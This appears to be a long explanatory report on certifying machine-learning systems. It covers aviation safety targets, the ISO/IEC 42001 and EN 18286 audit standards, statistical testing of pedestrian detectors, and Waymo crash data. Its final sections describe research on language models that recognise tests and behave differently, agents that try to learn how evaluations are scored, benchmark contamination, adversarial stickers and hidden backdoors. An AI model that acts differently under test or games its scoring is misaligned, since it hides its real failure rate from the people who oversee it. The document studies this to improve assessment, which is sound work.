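- how the model behaves inside and outside its operating conditions
- how large its errors are likely to be in use
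- how much statistical confidence its outputs deserve
- how much a small change in the input alters the output
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

Five of these are properties of the trained model, and the sixth is a property of the data. Applicants would then have to show that the deployed system meets the requirements.

The committee's slides describe a more mixed approach. SAE International & EUROCAE call it "performance-based" because safety in machine learning is a matter of performance thresholds and acceptable errors, but they also rely on a controlled process to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. In August 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) still called the draft a "Process Standard". EUROCAE has since dropped those words from the title, though this doesn't show that the balance of the requirements has changed.

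### What regulators have accepted so far

The FAA has already agreed with one company on how to certify a neural network in an aircraft. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, developed a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a small network in place of an algorithm that needs far more computation. Collins described the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then approved a document on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

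The function is at Level D, the lowest level with objectives under DO-178C, and the pilot can ignore its advice. It is also an easier case than a pedestrian detector, because testers can presumably check the network's output against the old algorithm's. The approval therefore shows that a network can be approved under the existing process, but not how to certify one that has no older algorithm to check against.

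Researchers have demonstrated machine learning one level higher, at Level C. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) cite work showing that machine learning can fit conventional aviation assurance up to that level, including a network that classifies runway signs. They write that standard verification and validation are not enough above Level C.

In Europe, EASA says it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are rules written for a particular design. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's summary for the September 2026 conference covers its guidance, research and proposed rules, but mentions no approved product.

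### How good does a sign detector have to be?

One case study shows how a developer could derive a pass-or-fail test for a network from an aviation safety target. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "no entry" sign. The system can also brake the aircraft, but Pai considers only the warning.

A missing warning counts as a minor failure, which may happen at most once in 1,000 flight hours. After dividing this allowance among the system's components and allowing for two signs per flight, the analysts are left with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ that the sign detector fails to confirm a sign. The network sees 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and conventional software confirms the sign if the network has found it in at least six of them. The detector therefore fails if the network misses the sign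 in seven or more. If p is the chance of a miss in one image, and the misses are independent, then

P(failure) = Σ C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to pick k images out of 12. The formula reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, and calculates that testers need at least 26,393 independent images to measure the miss rate precisely enough.

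But, as with successive video frames of a pedestrian, the misses are not independent. In the worst case, a network with a miss rate of 10% would miss the same one sign in ten in every image. The detector would then fail for 10% of signs, 500 times the permitted rate. Pai acknowledges the dependence but replies that the formula only sets the requirements, and that testers have to verify them with realistic sequences of images.

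The requirement for whole sequences is therefore decisive. By the 3/λ rule for 95% confidence, testers would need about 15,000 separate approaches to a sign without a missed warning. A company could do that much taxiing, partly in simulation if the simulated images are realistic enough.

Pai's analysis also corrects a 2024 study of the same system, which had allowed a miss rate of 0.19 and required only five detections out of 12. In Pai's formula, those values give a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit. Both analyses started from the same safety target, so a regulator has to check the derivation as well as the target.

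### The missing thresholds

Pai criticises the available guidance, including EASA's 2024 concept paper, for not explaining how to derive a model's performance requirements from a safety target. The guidance doesn't specify which measures to use or what values are acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the same choices to the developer. The FAA also expects applicants to write their own requirements for its six characteristics. Baby walkers, by contrast, all have to pass the same tipping test.

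ISO/PAS 8800 does not set a single required score for every network, for good reason. In Pai's example, the permissible miss rate varies from about 9% to 18%, depending on how many detections the software requires before it confirms a sign. Requiring a score of 95% from every detector would be too strict for some systems and too lax for others.

The reason is weaker for the vehicle as a whole. For decades, aviation regulators have set tolerable failure rates for whole functions, regardless of how those functions work, and Pai could start from one of those rates. Hawkins's team has to set its own limit on missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. A rival company could set a higher limit, follow the same steps and produce an equally complete assurance case for a more dangerous car.

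A fixed target would still help only where someone can test against it, and no one can do that for catastrophic aircraft failures. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the ED-324 committee has not agreed on any guidance for machine learning at Levels A and B.

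## Certifying the organisation: ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management system standard, like ISO 9001. It sets requirements for how an organisation runs its work with AI, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 and the aviation drafts concern one network in one kind of vehicle or aircraft. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply ISO/IEC 42001, from a developer of large language models to a hospital that buys a scheduling tool.

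India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Top management must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide resources. The organisation then sets AI objectives, which must be measurable "if practicable", and decides which risks it will accept. It assesses its risks against those criteria, considering their possible consequences and, where applicable, their likelihood. A separate impact assessment covers how the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies.

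Next, the organisation chooses controls, which are measures for limiting the risks. An annex lists 38. Most require the organisation to define or document something, such as where its data came from, how staff can report concerns, or how it will tell users about incidents. The organisation doesn't have to use them all and may add its own. It records its choices in a "statement of applicability", with a reason for every control it includes or leaves out. A designated manager then approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk.

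The remaining requirements are that the organisation audits itself at planned intervals, top management reviews the results, and staff correct what went wrong. For example, if customers report that a pedestrian detector misses people in fog, and this breaches one of the supplier's own requirements, the supplier must deal with the consequences, find the cause, check for similar faults elsewhere, and record what it did. Testing the finished detector would not show whether the supplier would do this.

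### What the auditors do

Certifiers of management systems follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. In the first stage of an audit, they read the organisation's documents and judge whether it is ready for the second. In the second stage, they interview staff, watch them work and read records to check whether people do what the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit every year.

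At the detector's supplier, auditors would read the policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability. They might ask the person in charge of data how the team catches wrong labels, then pick a few of last year's releases and ask for the test report and sign-off for each. A missing sign-off would count as a nonconformity, which the supplier would have to correct. But auditors check only a sample. If one release in ten skipped its tests, an auditor who picks five at random has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of picking none of the untested ones.

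ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006, introduced additional rules for AI in July 2025. Each auditor needs at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection and at least one year related to AI. The team together must understand machine learning, risk assessment and the client's technical field, and be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. Because experience of auditing AI management is still scarce, people may lead audits during a transition period if they have completed three information security audits instead of three under ISO/IEC 42001.

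Certifiers must not advise a client on managing AI or carry out its internal audits. Before the audit, they must ask whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If they can't adequately audit the management system without that material, the audit can't go ahead until the client grants access. An auditor could often assess the management system without inspecting the model, though, so the client might not have to grant access to it.

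The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and state that it does not authorise the holder to label products, processes or services. A supplier can therefore say it has a certified management system, but it can't put the mark on the detector.

### Whether anybody has to examine the model

ISO/IEC 42001 does not require the auditor to test a trained model, and it sets no score that a model must reach, though a few of its requirements come close. One control requires the organisation to define and document how it will verify and validate each AI system, and the criteria it will use. Another requires it to ensure that "appropriate requirements" are met before deployment. The organisation must also carry out its risk treatment plan and check that the plan works, and that check will often be impossible without running the model.

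The most direct instruction, in the guidance on the verification control, is that the organisation should evaluate the system against its documented criteria. "Should" marks a recommendation, and organisations don't have to justify departing from the guidance. If the system doesn't meet the criteria, the organisation may, under the guidance, reconsider the performance requirements or intended use, or manage the shortcomings in some other way.

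An organisation can therefore bind itself to testing. If the supplier has written that every release must detect 95% of pedestrians in fog, an auditor can ask for the test result and object if there is none. If the supplier wrote 80% or left fog out, the auditor has much weaker grounds for objecting and would have to argue that the requirement contradicts the supplier's own risk assessment.

The choice of measure matters as much as the figure, as it did for Hawkins's sign detector. As an example, the guidance mentions the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

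F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A pedestrian detector with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.85 has an F1 score of about 0.90, and so does one with the two values swapped. The first misses 15% of pedestrians and the second 5%, but a supplier that set a minimum F1 of 0.89 could release either. Under the guidance, organisations should base the choice on the effects of false alarms and misses, but they make that judgment themselves.

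### Certificates at AI companies

Several leading AI companies hold certificates. Anthropic (2025) announced its accredited certification in January 2025 and described it as independent validation of its framework for identifying and reducing risks. The certificate covers the company's AI management system, not its Claude models. The Cloud Security Alliance has listed Anthropic in its STAR Registry since October 2025 (*STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC*, 2025).

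Other companies have obtained certificates for how they manage particular services. In November 2024, Amazon's cloud division announced a certificate covering four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from Anthropic and other developers. Microsoft followed in 2025 with a certificate for its 365 Copilot assistant. A customer who uses Claude through Bedrock is therefore buying a model built by one certified organisation from another, and neither organisation's certificate measures how often Claude gives dangerous answers.

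The software company ServiceNow publishes the scope of its certificate in more detail. The certificate covers only the management system behind the company's AI agents, tools and utilities, which use both its own models and other companies'. It applies to ServiceNow as a producer and provider of AI, under a statement of applicability dated 22 August 2025. Anyone who wants to know what the auditors checked needs that statement, because companies certified under the same standard can choose different controls.

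### Risk to the organisation and risk from the product

The European Commission didn't choose ISO/IEC 42001 as the standard for the quality management that the EU's AI Act requires from providers of high-risk systems. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the standard's goals and definitions don't match those of the Act. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) in 2024, had explained in more detail that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act is meant to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. It called for standards that address the risks of each product, from its first design to its use on the market.

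The criticism is right about the structure of ISO/IEC 42001 but can make the standard sound narrower than it is. The risk assessment has to include consequences for individuals and societies, and the impact assessment covers only those consequences. However, the standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which may be good or bad, and the risks an organisation must identify are those that help or hinder its AI objectives. The organisation also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the standard doesn't limit how much danger to other people it may accept. A supplier that wanted to enter the market quickly could consider the danger to pedestrians, record that its detector will miss some of them in fog, decide that this is tolerable, and have a manager sign the decision.

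### EN 18286

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote a new standard, EN 18286, instead. They approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it was formally adopted on 12 July and applied as a harmonised standard from 14 October.

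The draft of EN 18286 that went out for comment in October 2025, partly reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines basic terms differently from ISO/IEC 42001.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286, draft of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| For whom | Anyone who provides or uses AI | Providers of AI systems |
| What the management system covers | The activities the organisation places within its boundaries | A stated set of AI systems |
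| What "risk" means | The effect of uncertainty, good or bad | The probability of harm combined with its severity |
| How the organisation chooses measures | It selects controls and justifies its selection | It must show that each system meets every legal requirement that applies |

In the draft, "quality" means meeting the regulations, whereas ISO 9001's concept also includes what customers expect, according to a note in the draft. A program that ranks job applicants could satisfy its customers and still lack quality in the draft's sense if it kept no record of its operation. The draft lists seven groups of essential requirements for high-risk systems: risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for the organisations that use the system, human oversight, and accuracy together with robustness and cybersecurity.

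The provider must write a strategy for meeting these requirements and choose how to demonstrate that it meets each one. It may follow another harmonised standard or use its own technical solution. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft, Smith explains that providers may not make arbitrary choices, such as picking from a list of controls as in ISO/IEC 42001. The supplier of the pedestrian detector could no longer drop a requirement just because its own risk assessment made it seem unnecessary.

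This ties the management system much more closely to the artifact. A provider can't show that a system is accurate and robust without measuring it. The draft defines verification as confirming through "objective evidence" that the system meets its requirements, and mentions tests in real conditions as one way to check measures that protect fundamental rights. The published version also covers verification and validation, changes to AI systems, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, according to BSI's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

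But EN 18286 is still a standard for the provider's procedures. The accuracy required varies by system, and the JRC researchers doubted that standards could set thresholds for every high-risk system. They wanted standards to define how providers must choose and justify their own thresholds. Auditors could then reject a badly argued threshold, which they can hardly do under ISO/IEC 42001, but two competent providers could still choose different ones.

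Organisations can use both standards. In March 2026, CEN adopted ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) unchanged as a European standard. EN 18286 includes a comparison of the two standards for organisations that already follow ISO/IEC 42001.

### The case for regulating management

*Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by the American policy researchers Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, explains when regulating how a firm manages its hazards, rather than checking its product, is the best option available. A regulator can intervene at three points. It can tell firms what technology to use, such as a guard on every saw. It can set a result, such as a limit on emissions, and measure whether firms achieve it. Or it can require firms to study their own hazards and plan how to control them. For example, food safety rules require processors to identify the steps at which contamination could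 occur.

Which of these works best depends on how similar the firms are and how easily the regulator can measure the result.

| | Results are easy to measure | Results are hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Firms are similar | Prescribe technology or set a result | Prescribe technology |
| Firms differ | Set a result | Require firms to manage their risks |

If firms differ, no single technology suits them all, and if the regulator also can't measure results, it can't set limits on them. The firms know their own operations best, so the regulator requires them to use that knowledge. Coglianese and Lazer warn that this works only if firms want roughly what the public wants or the regulator watches them closely, because a firm can write a plan without meaning to carry it out.

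Coglianese and Colton Crum applied the argument to AI in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025). They consider AI too varied and changeable for fixed barriers and recommend management-based rules instead. They compare these rules to a dog's leash, which allows movement but protects others only while somebody holds it firmly.

AI in general fits the bottom right corner of the table, because a single rule covering both chatbots and pedestrian detectors could hardly specify a technology or a score. But individual applications often don't fit there. Testers can measure how often a pedestrian detector misses people in a given set of images, and Pai derived a limit for a sign detector from an aviation safety target. Where a regulator can measure failures and set a limit in this way, the theory favours requiring a result. It favours certifying management mainly for failures that are too rare to measure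 or that nobody has thought to test for.

The firms' incentives also vary. A food company that poisons its customers will lose them, so it has its own reasons to plan well. The developer of a program that ranks job applicants sells to employers, and applicants who are wrongly rejected will rarely find out. An audit that the developer pays for is least reliable when the developer has little reason of its own to prevent harm, which is also when the audit is most needed.

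### How audits become paperwork

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, described a danger of auditing. Auditors can't check everything an organisation does, so they check its system for controlling itself. The organisation learns to produce what auditors can check, which improves its files but may not change the work they describe. In a 2012 article, the Canadian management researcher Olivier Boiral compared ISO certificates to academic degrees. In Boiral's interviews, some organisations put their records in order shortly before the auditors came, like students who cram for an exam and then forget the material.

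Nearly all of the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 produce a document. It is far easier for an auditor to confirm that an impact assessment exists than to confirm that it changed a decision.

A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues in 2013, showed how much an audit can depend on who pays the auditor. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and these auditors reported many plants as just within the legal limit when their emissions were above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

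The experiment shows that auditors may shade even a plain measurement in favour of a paying client. These auditors measured emissions, which are a result, so the experiment doesn't show that management audits are false. However, an auditor of management has more room for judgment, and companies that seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001 also choose and pay their certifiers. The ban on consulting in ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't remove this conflict of interest, although it removes another.

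### What happens after certification

Researchers have compared certified and uncertified organisations in other fields. David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) matched Californian companies that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that had not, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales and employment grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. The study suggests that certification is good for business, but it did not measure whether products got better or safer. Companies that were already well run may also have been more likely to seek a certificate, and matching can only partly correct for this.

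A closer test is a 2024 study of OHSAS 18001, a former standard for managing safety at work. Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Toffel used government injury data to compare certified American workplaces with similar uncertified ones. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries, and certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about a further 20%. This is probably the best evidence that an audited management system can prevent harm. However, the people at risk were the firm's own workers, whose injuries cost it money, and a workplace can count its injuries and learn from them.

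Laws that require planning have also had some effect. In the 1990s, 14 American states made factories study their use of toxic chemicals and plan reductions, usually without requiring them to carry out the plans. Lori Bennear (2007) used data on about 31,000 plants and found that those under the planning laws reduced toxic releases by roughly 30% more than those in other states, but the difference faded after about six years. The plants reported their own releases, so better or more selective reporting may explain part of the difference.

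The chemical industry's own programme, Responsible Care, did worse. Its members promised to follow codes for managing safety and pollution, at first without independent certification. Using data on 3,278 American plants from 1988 to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) estimated that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants owned by other firms.

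Together, the studies suggest that management requirements can reduce harm when someone outside the firm checks that they are met and the firm can see the harm it causes. The studies can't establish how well ISO/IEC 42001 works, because none of them concerns AI. A factory that plans to use less solvent knows what effect that will have, but a developer that improves its procedures for training a network can be less sure of the effect, because the same procedure can produce networks with different weaknesses.

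### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to women in dozens of countries. European law required an independent body to approve its quality system, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier separate from TÜV SÜD. The approved design used medical-grade silicone gel. From about 2001, PIP filled most of its implants with its own cheaper gel, which contained industrial silicone.

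According to a 2017 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. In that time it never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's staff hid the evidence of the industrial gel before the auditors arrived, so the quality system appeared to be in good order. The fraud ended in March 2010, when French inspectors came to the factory after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. A French court convicted the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

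Testing the implants could have exposed the fraud years earlier. The medical-grade gel was a known substance, so a laboratory could have compared it with the gel in an implant bought from a clinic. By most accounts, PIP still used the approved gel in about a quarter of its implants. If so, the chance that at least one of three randomly chosen implants contained the wrong gel would have been 1 − 0.25³, or 98%. A British government review in 2012 found that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, though it found no evidence that the gel was toxic.

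The purchase records, which are process evidence, might also have exposed PIP. TÜV Rheinland's audits failed because they relied on what the company chose to show during visits it knew about in advance. The Court held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there were signs that a device might not comply. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation now requires certifiers to visit manufacturers of such implants without notice at least once every five years and to test samples of their products.

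An AI certifier could borrow part of this remedy. It could take a copy of the model from the company's servers without warning and compare its cryptographic hash with that of the model in the test reports. This would catch a company that had swapped the tested model for a cheaper one, just as a similar check would have caught PIP. But PIP's implants could be compared with an approved gel, whereas a matching hash shows only that customers are using the model the company tested, not whether those tests would have found the model's dangerous failures.

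## Testing the trained system from outside

In black-box testing, testers feed inputs to the finished system and check the outputs without examining what happens in between. Unreadable weights hardly interfere with this, as Salay and Czarnecki's scores for the ISO 26262 methods showed. Whether the tests would find a model's dangerous failures depends mostly on how many inputs the testers try and where they get them.

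In one respect, a trained network suits statistical testing better than most software. The formulas Ladkin discusses assume that a program starts each task from the same state. An operating system usually doesn't, because something it did an hour ago can affect what it does now. A network that only passes numbers forward from layer to layer has no memory, as Pai points out for the runway sign detector, so its output depends only on the current input.

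### Thirty thousand encounters

Suppose a carmaker wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that its detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000. By the 3/λ rule, the testers need about 30,000 encounters without a miss. Each encounter involves one person in the car's path and lasts from when that person comes into view until the car has stopped or passed.

A miss doesn't sink the claim, but it makes the test longer. The same arithmetic gives these totals for 95% confidence:

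| Misses during the test | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

The testers have to choose a row in advance. If they keep adding encounters until the results fit one of the rows, a bad detector has more than a 5% chance of passing. If the developers retrain the network to fix a miss, the count restarts from zero.

Whether one miss in 10,000 is good enough depends on how often a car has to brake for a pedestrian. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, estimates that human drivers would have had about 93 crashes that injured a pedestrian over the 271.3 million miles its cars covered, or one every 2.9 million miles. As an illustration, if a car had to brake for a pedestrian once every 100 miles and every miss injured someone, one miss in 10,000 would mean an injury every million miles, about three times the human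 rate. To match human drivers, the detector could miss at most one pedestrian in 29,000, and the test would require about 87,000 encounters without a miss.

The limits in IEC 61508 are stricter. At 25 miles an hour, the same detector would fail about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour. According to Ladkin's table, a continuously running safety function must fail less than 10⁻⁵ times per hour at the lowest of the standard's four levels and less than 10⁻⁸ at the highest. Showing that the detector meets the highest level would take 75 million encounters without a miss. A real car may still detect a person the detector first missed, either a moment later or by radar, but testers can count that only if they test the whole car.

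### What the calculation takes for granted

Pai writes a network's failure rate as a sum over all possible inputs x:

P(failure) = Σ wrong(x) · P(x)

Here wrong(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and P(x) is how often x occurs in use. A trained network that no longer learns gives the same answer to the same image every time, so the only randomness is in which images the car encounters. The failure rate can therefore rise when the car moves to a rainier city, even though the network's weights have not changed.

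The 30,000 encounters also have to be independent, and successive video frames are not. If each person stays in view for three seconds at 30 frames a second, 30,000 frames contain only 333 people. A perfect score on 333 people supports a claim of fewer than one miss in 111. Even encounters with different people may not be independent if the testers filmed them all at one crossing on one sunny afternoon.

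The test encounters must also come from the conditions in which the car will drive, and even small differences can matter. Ladkin describes software that stops doing its critical job when one particular combination of inputs switches it into a maintenance mode. The supplier's operating records don't contain that combination, but the customer's application produces it now and then, so the software fails regularly even though the inputs otherwise match those in the records.

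Testers also have to notice every failure. People usually label the test images, and the pedestrians they miss are often the same ones the detector misses, such as those in dark clothes. If the labellers miss one person in 1,000 and the detector misses exactly those people, the detector will get a perfect score even though it misses ten times as many people as the claimed limit allows.

Even a test that meets all these conditions can fail to reveal a serious weakness, because rare situations barely affect an average. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 happens on a foggy night, and the detector misses 5% of people then and nobody otherwise. Its overall miss rate is one in 20,000, so the carmaker's claim is true. The test would include about 30 foggy encounters, with a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) that the detector misses nobody in them.

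### Going after the rare cases

Testers can instead test each condition separately. If the detector misses nothing in 3,000 foggy encounters, they can claim a miss rate below one in 1,000 in fog. Since fog makes up a thousandth of all encounters, it then adds at most one miss per million encounters to the overall rate. This takes far fewer tests than waiting for fog to occur by chance, but the testers have to think of testing in fog and know how common it is.

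Simulation supplies scenes that are too rare or dangerous to film. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its own driving software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These are strong results on the mistakes that people make, but human crashes can't include mistakes that only a machine would make, and a simulated image may leave out whatever would have confused the real camera.

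Testers can also get around the missing specification by changing an input in a way that should have a known effect and checking whether the output changes accordingly. They don't need to know the right answer for the original input. Jang (2026) tested a language model this way in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. The model read reports of crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS) and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Jang made 12 kinds of edits to 50 reports. When an edit added an injury, an airbag or another stated reason to call the police, the model raised its rating in 94% to 100% of cases. Edits it was instructed to ignore, such as a different company name, still changed the rating about 18% of the time. The pedestrian detector's developers could do the same with Salay and Czarnecki's invariants, such as the one about added snow.

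Adversarial testing goes further by searching for the input changes that do the most damage. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and the network they had targeted mistook it for a different sign in 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving car. They used the network's internals to design the stickers, but attackers can often succeed using only its outputs. Adversarial testing finds failures that random testing would almost never find, which matters if someone might cause them deliberately. It doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how often such inputs will occur. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, and almost no evidence that a network is free of the carefully hidden backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed.

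### What driverless mileage shows

Driving on public roads avoids most of these problems because the conditions are real and nobody has to label the crashes, but it involves the public in the test. American operators of driverless cars must report crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo also publishes its mileage. The table compares Waymo's crashes up to June 2026 with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets in the same cities. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The 95% intervals allow only for chance in Waymo's counts, since Waymo has shown that uncertainty in the human figures hardly matters once those figures cover more than 100 million miles.

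| Kind of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers of the company's first 56.7 million miles. The study found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Crashes of this type that caused injuries were 96% less frequent than among human drivers, with a confidence interval from 87% to 99%. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common than among human drivers.

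The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (*Rise of the machines*, 2026) read the crash reports that operators had filed and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. This matters because operators have had to report even trivial scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. They judged that an ordinary driver would have reported 22% of the crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Allowing only for chance, the 68% reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%.

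That is lower than Waymo's 82% because it includes crashes that only damaged property. For crashes with injuries, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

Some driverless cars have no passengers to hurt, but this probably accounts for only a small part of the reduction in the crash rate. Jang found that about half of the driverless cars that crashed were empty. Somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, and the empty cars explained about 42% of that gap. But as Waymo points out, an airbag opens whether or not anyone is sitting behind it, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes with injuries.

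The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models and 92% fewer than human-driven cars overall. Nobody has a comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, and Waymo itself considers its mileage too low to tell. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), Americans have died on the roads at a rate of about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. To show a lower rate with 95% confidence, a fleet would have to drive 214 to 273 million miles without a death, or up to 430 million with one. Waymo has only just reached that range, and the national rate includes rural roads and freeways, which Waymo's comparison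 leaves out. A fleet that was only 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive roughly 5 billion miles to show it.

The evidence also comes almost entirely from one company's cars. IIHS notes that other operators don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Jang compared the mix of crashes instead, which doesn't require mileage, and found that driverless cars had relatively few single-vehicle crashes and few crashes while turning across traffic. In rear-end crashes, they were far less likely than human-driven cars to hit the car in front. This comparison covers every operator in principle, but under the stricter definition of "driverless", 455 of the 456 crashes involved Waymo cars.

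For an assessor, the main limitation is that Waymo's total combines many releases of its software. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for firm conclusions. The figures are therefore strong evidence about a series of systems and the company that keeps revising them, but weaker evidence about the release now on the road. They also don't show how well the pedestrian detector works on its own, because it operates alongside other sensors and software. Nor do they cover snow, because the cities in the comparison get hardly any.

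### Models without operating conditions

A carmaker can restrict a car to certain cities and weather, but a general-purpose language model may have to write a poem, check a contract or advise someone on chest pain, and its users keep finding new uses for it. Nobody can write down P(x) in Pai's sum for such a model, so a test score is an average over the questions the testers happened to choose. Rare failures also add up when a model is widely used. If a model gets through 30,000 realistic conversations without a dangerous answer, its failure rate is probably below one in 10,000, but a service with 100 million conversations a day could still give up to 10,000 dangerous answers in that time.

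Developers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Many are public, so the questions and answers can end up in a later model's training data, which is called contamination. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by writing more than 1,000 new school mathematics problems to match a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost little. New or secret questions avoid contamination for a while, but testing a model on secret questions reveals them to whoever runs the model.

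### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Similarly, regulators revealed in 2015 that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected laboratory conditions and cut emissions only there. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but training can give a language model the ability to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

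In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, also found that leading models can often recognise tests. Their tool measures how easily models recognise a particular benchmark as a test, so developers can find out which of their safety tests are recognisable.

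Small models seem to recognise tests more crudely than large ones. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) studied models with fewer than 14 billion weights and found that the smaller ones relied on a few phrases to judge whether they were being tested. Models near 12 billion weights reasoned more about the situation and had memorised more of the benchmarks. Rewording a test might therefore stop a small model from recognising it, but not a large one.

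*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal signals distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined, with scores above 0.7, but a model can have such a signal without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which ran eight experiments on 37 open models, treats whether a model recognises a test and whether it then behaves differently as separate questions. It warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead if they don't specify which of the two was measured. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in August 2026 that some AI agents had tried to learn how an evaluation was scored.

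More testing doesn't help if a model behaves differently in tests it recognises. Suppose it gives dangerous answers to 1% of risky requests in real use but to none in those tests, and it recognises 90% of tests. Testers will measure a rate of 0.1%. A larger test will reduce the sampling error but not this bias, so it will only make testers more confident in a figure that is a tenth of the true rate.

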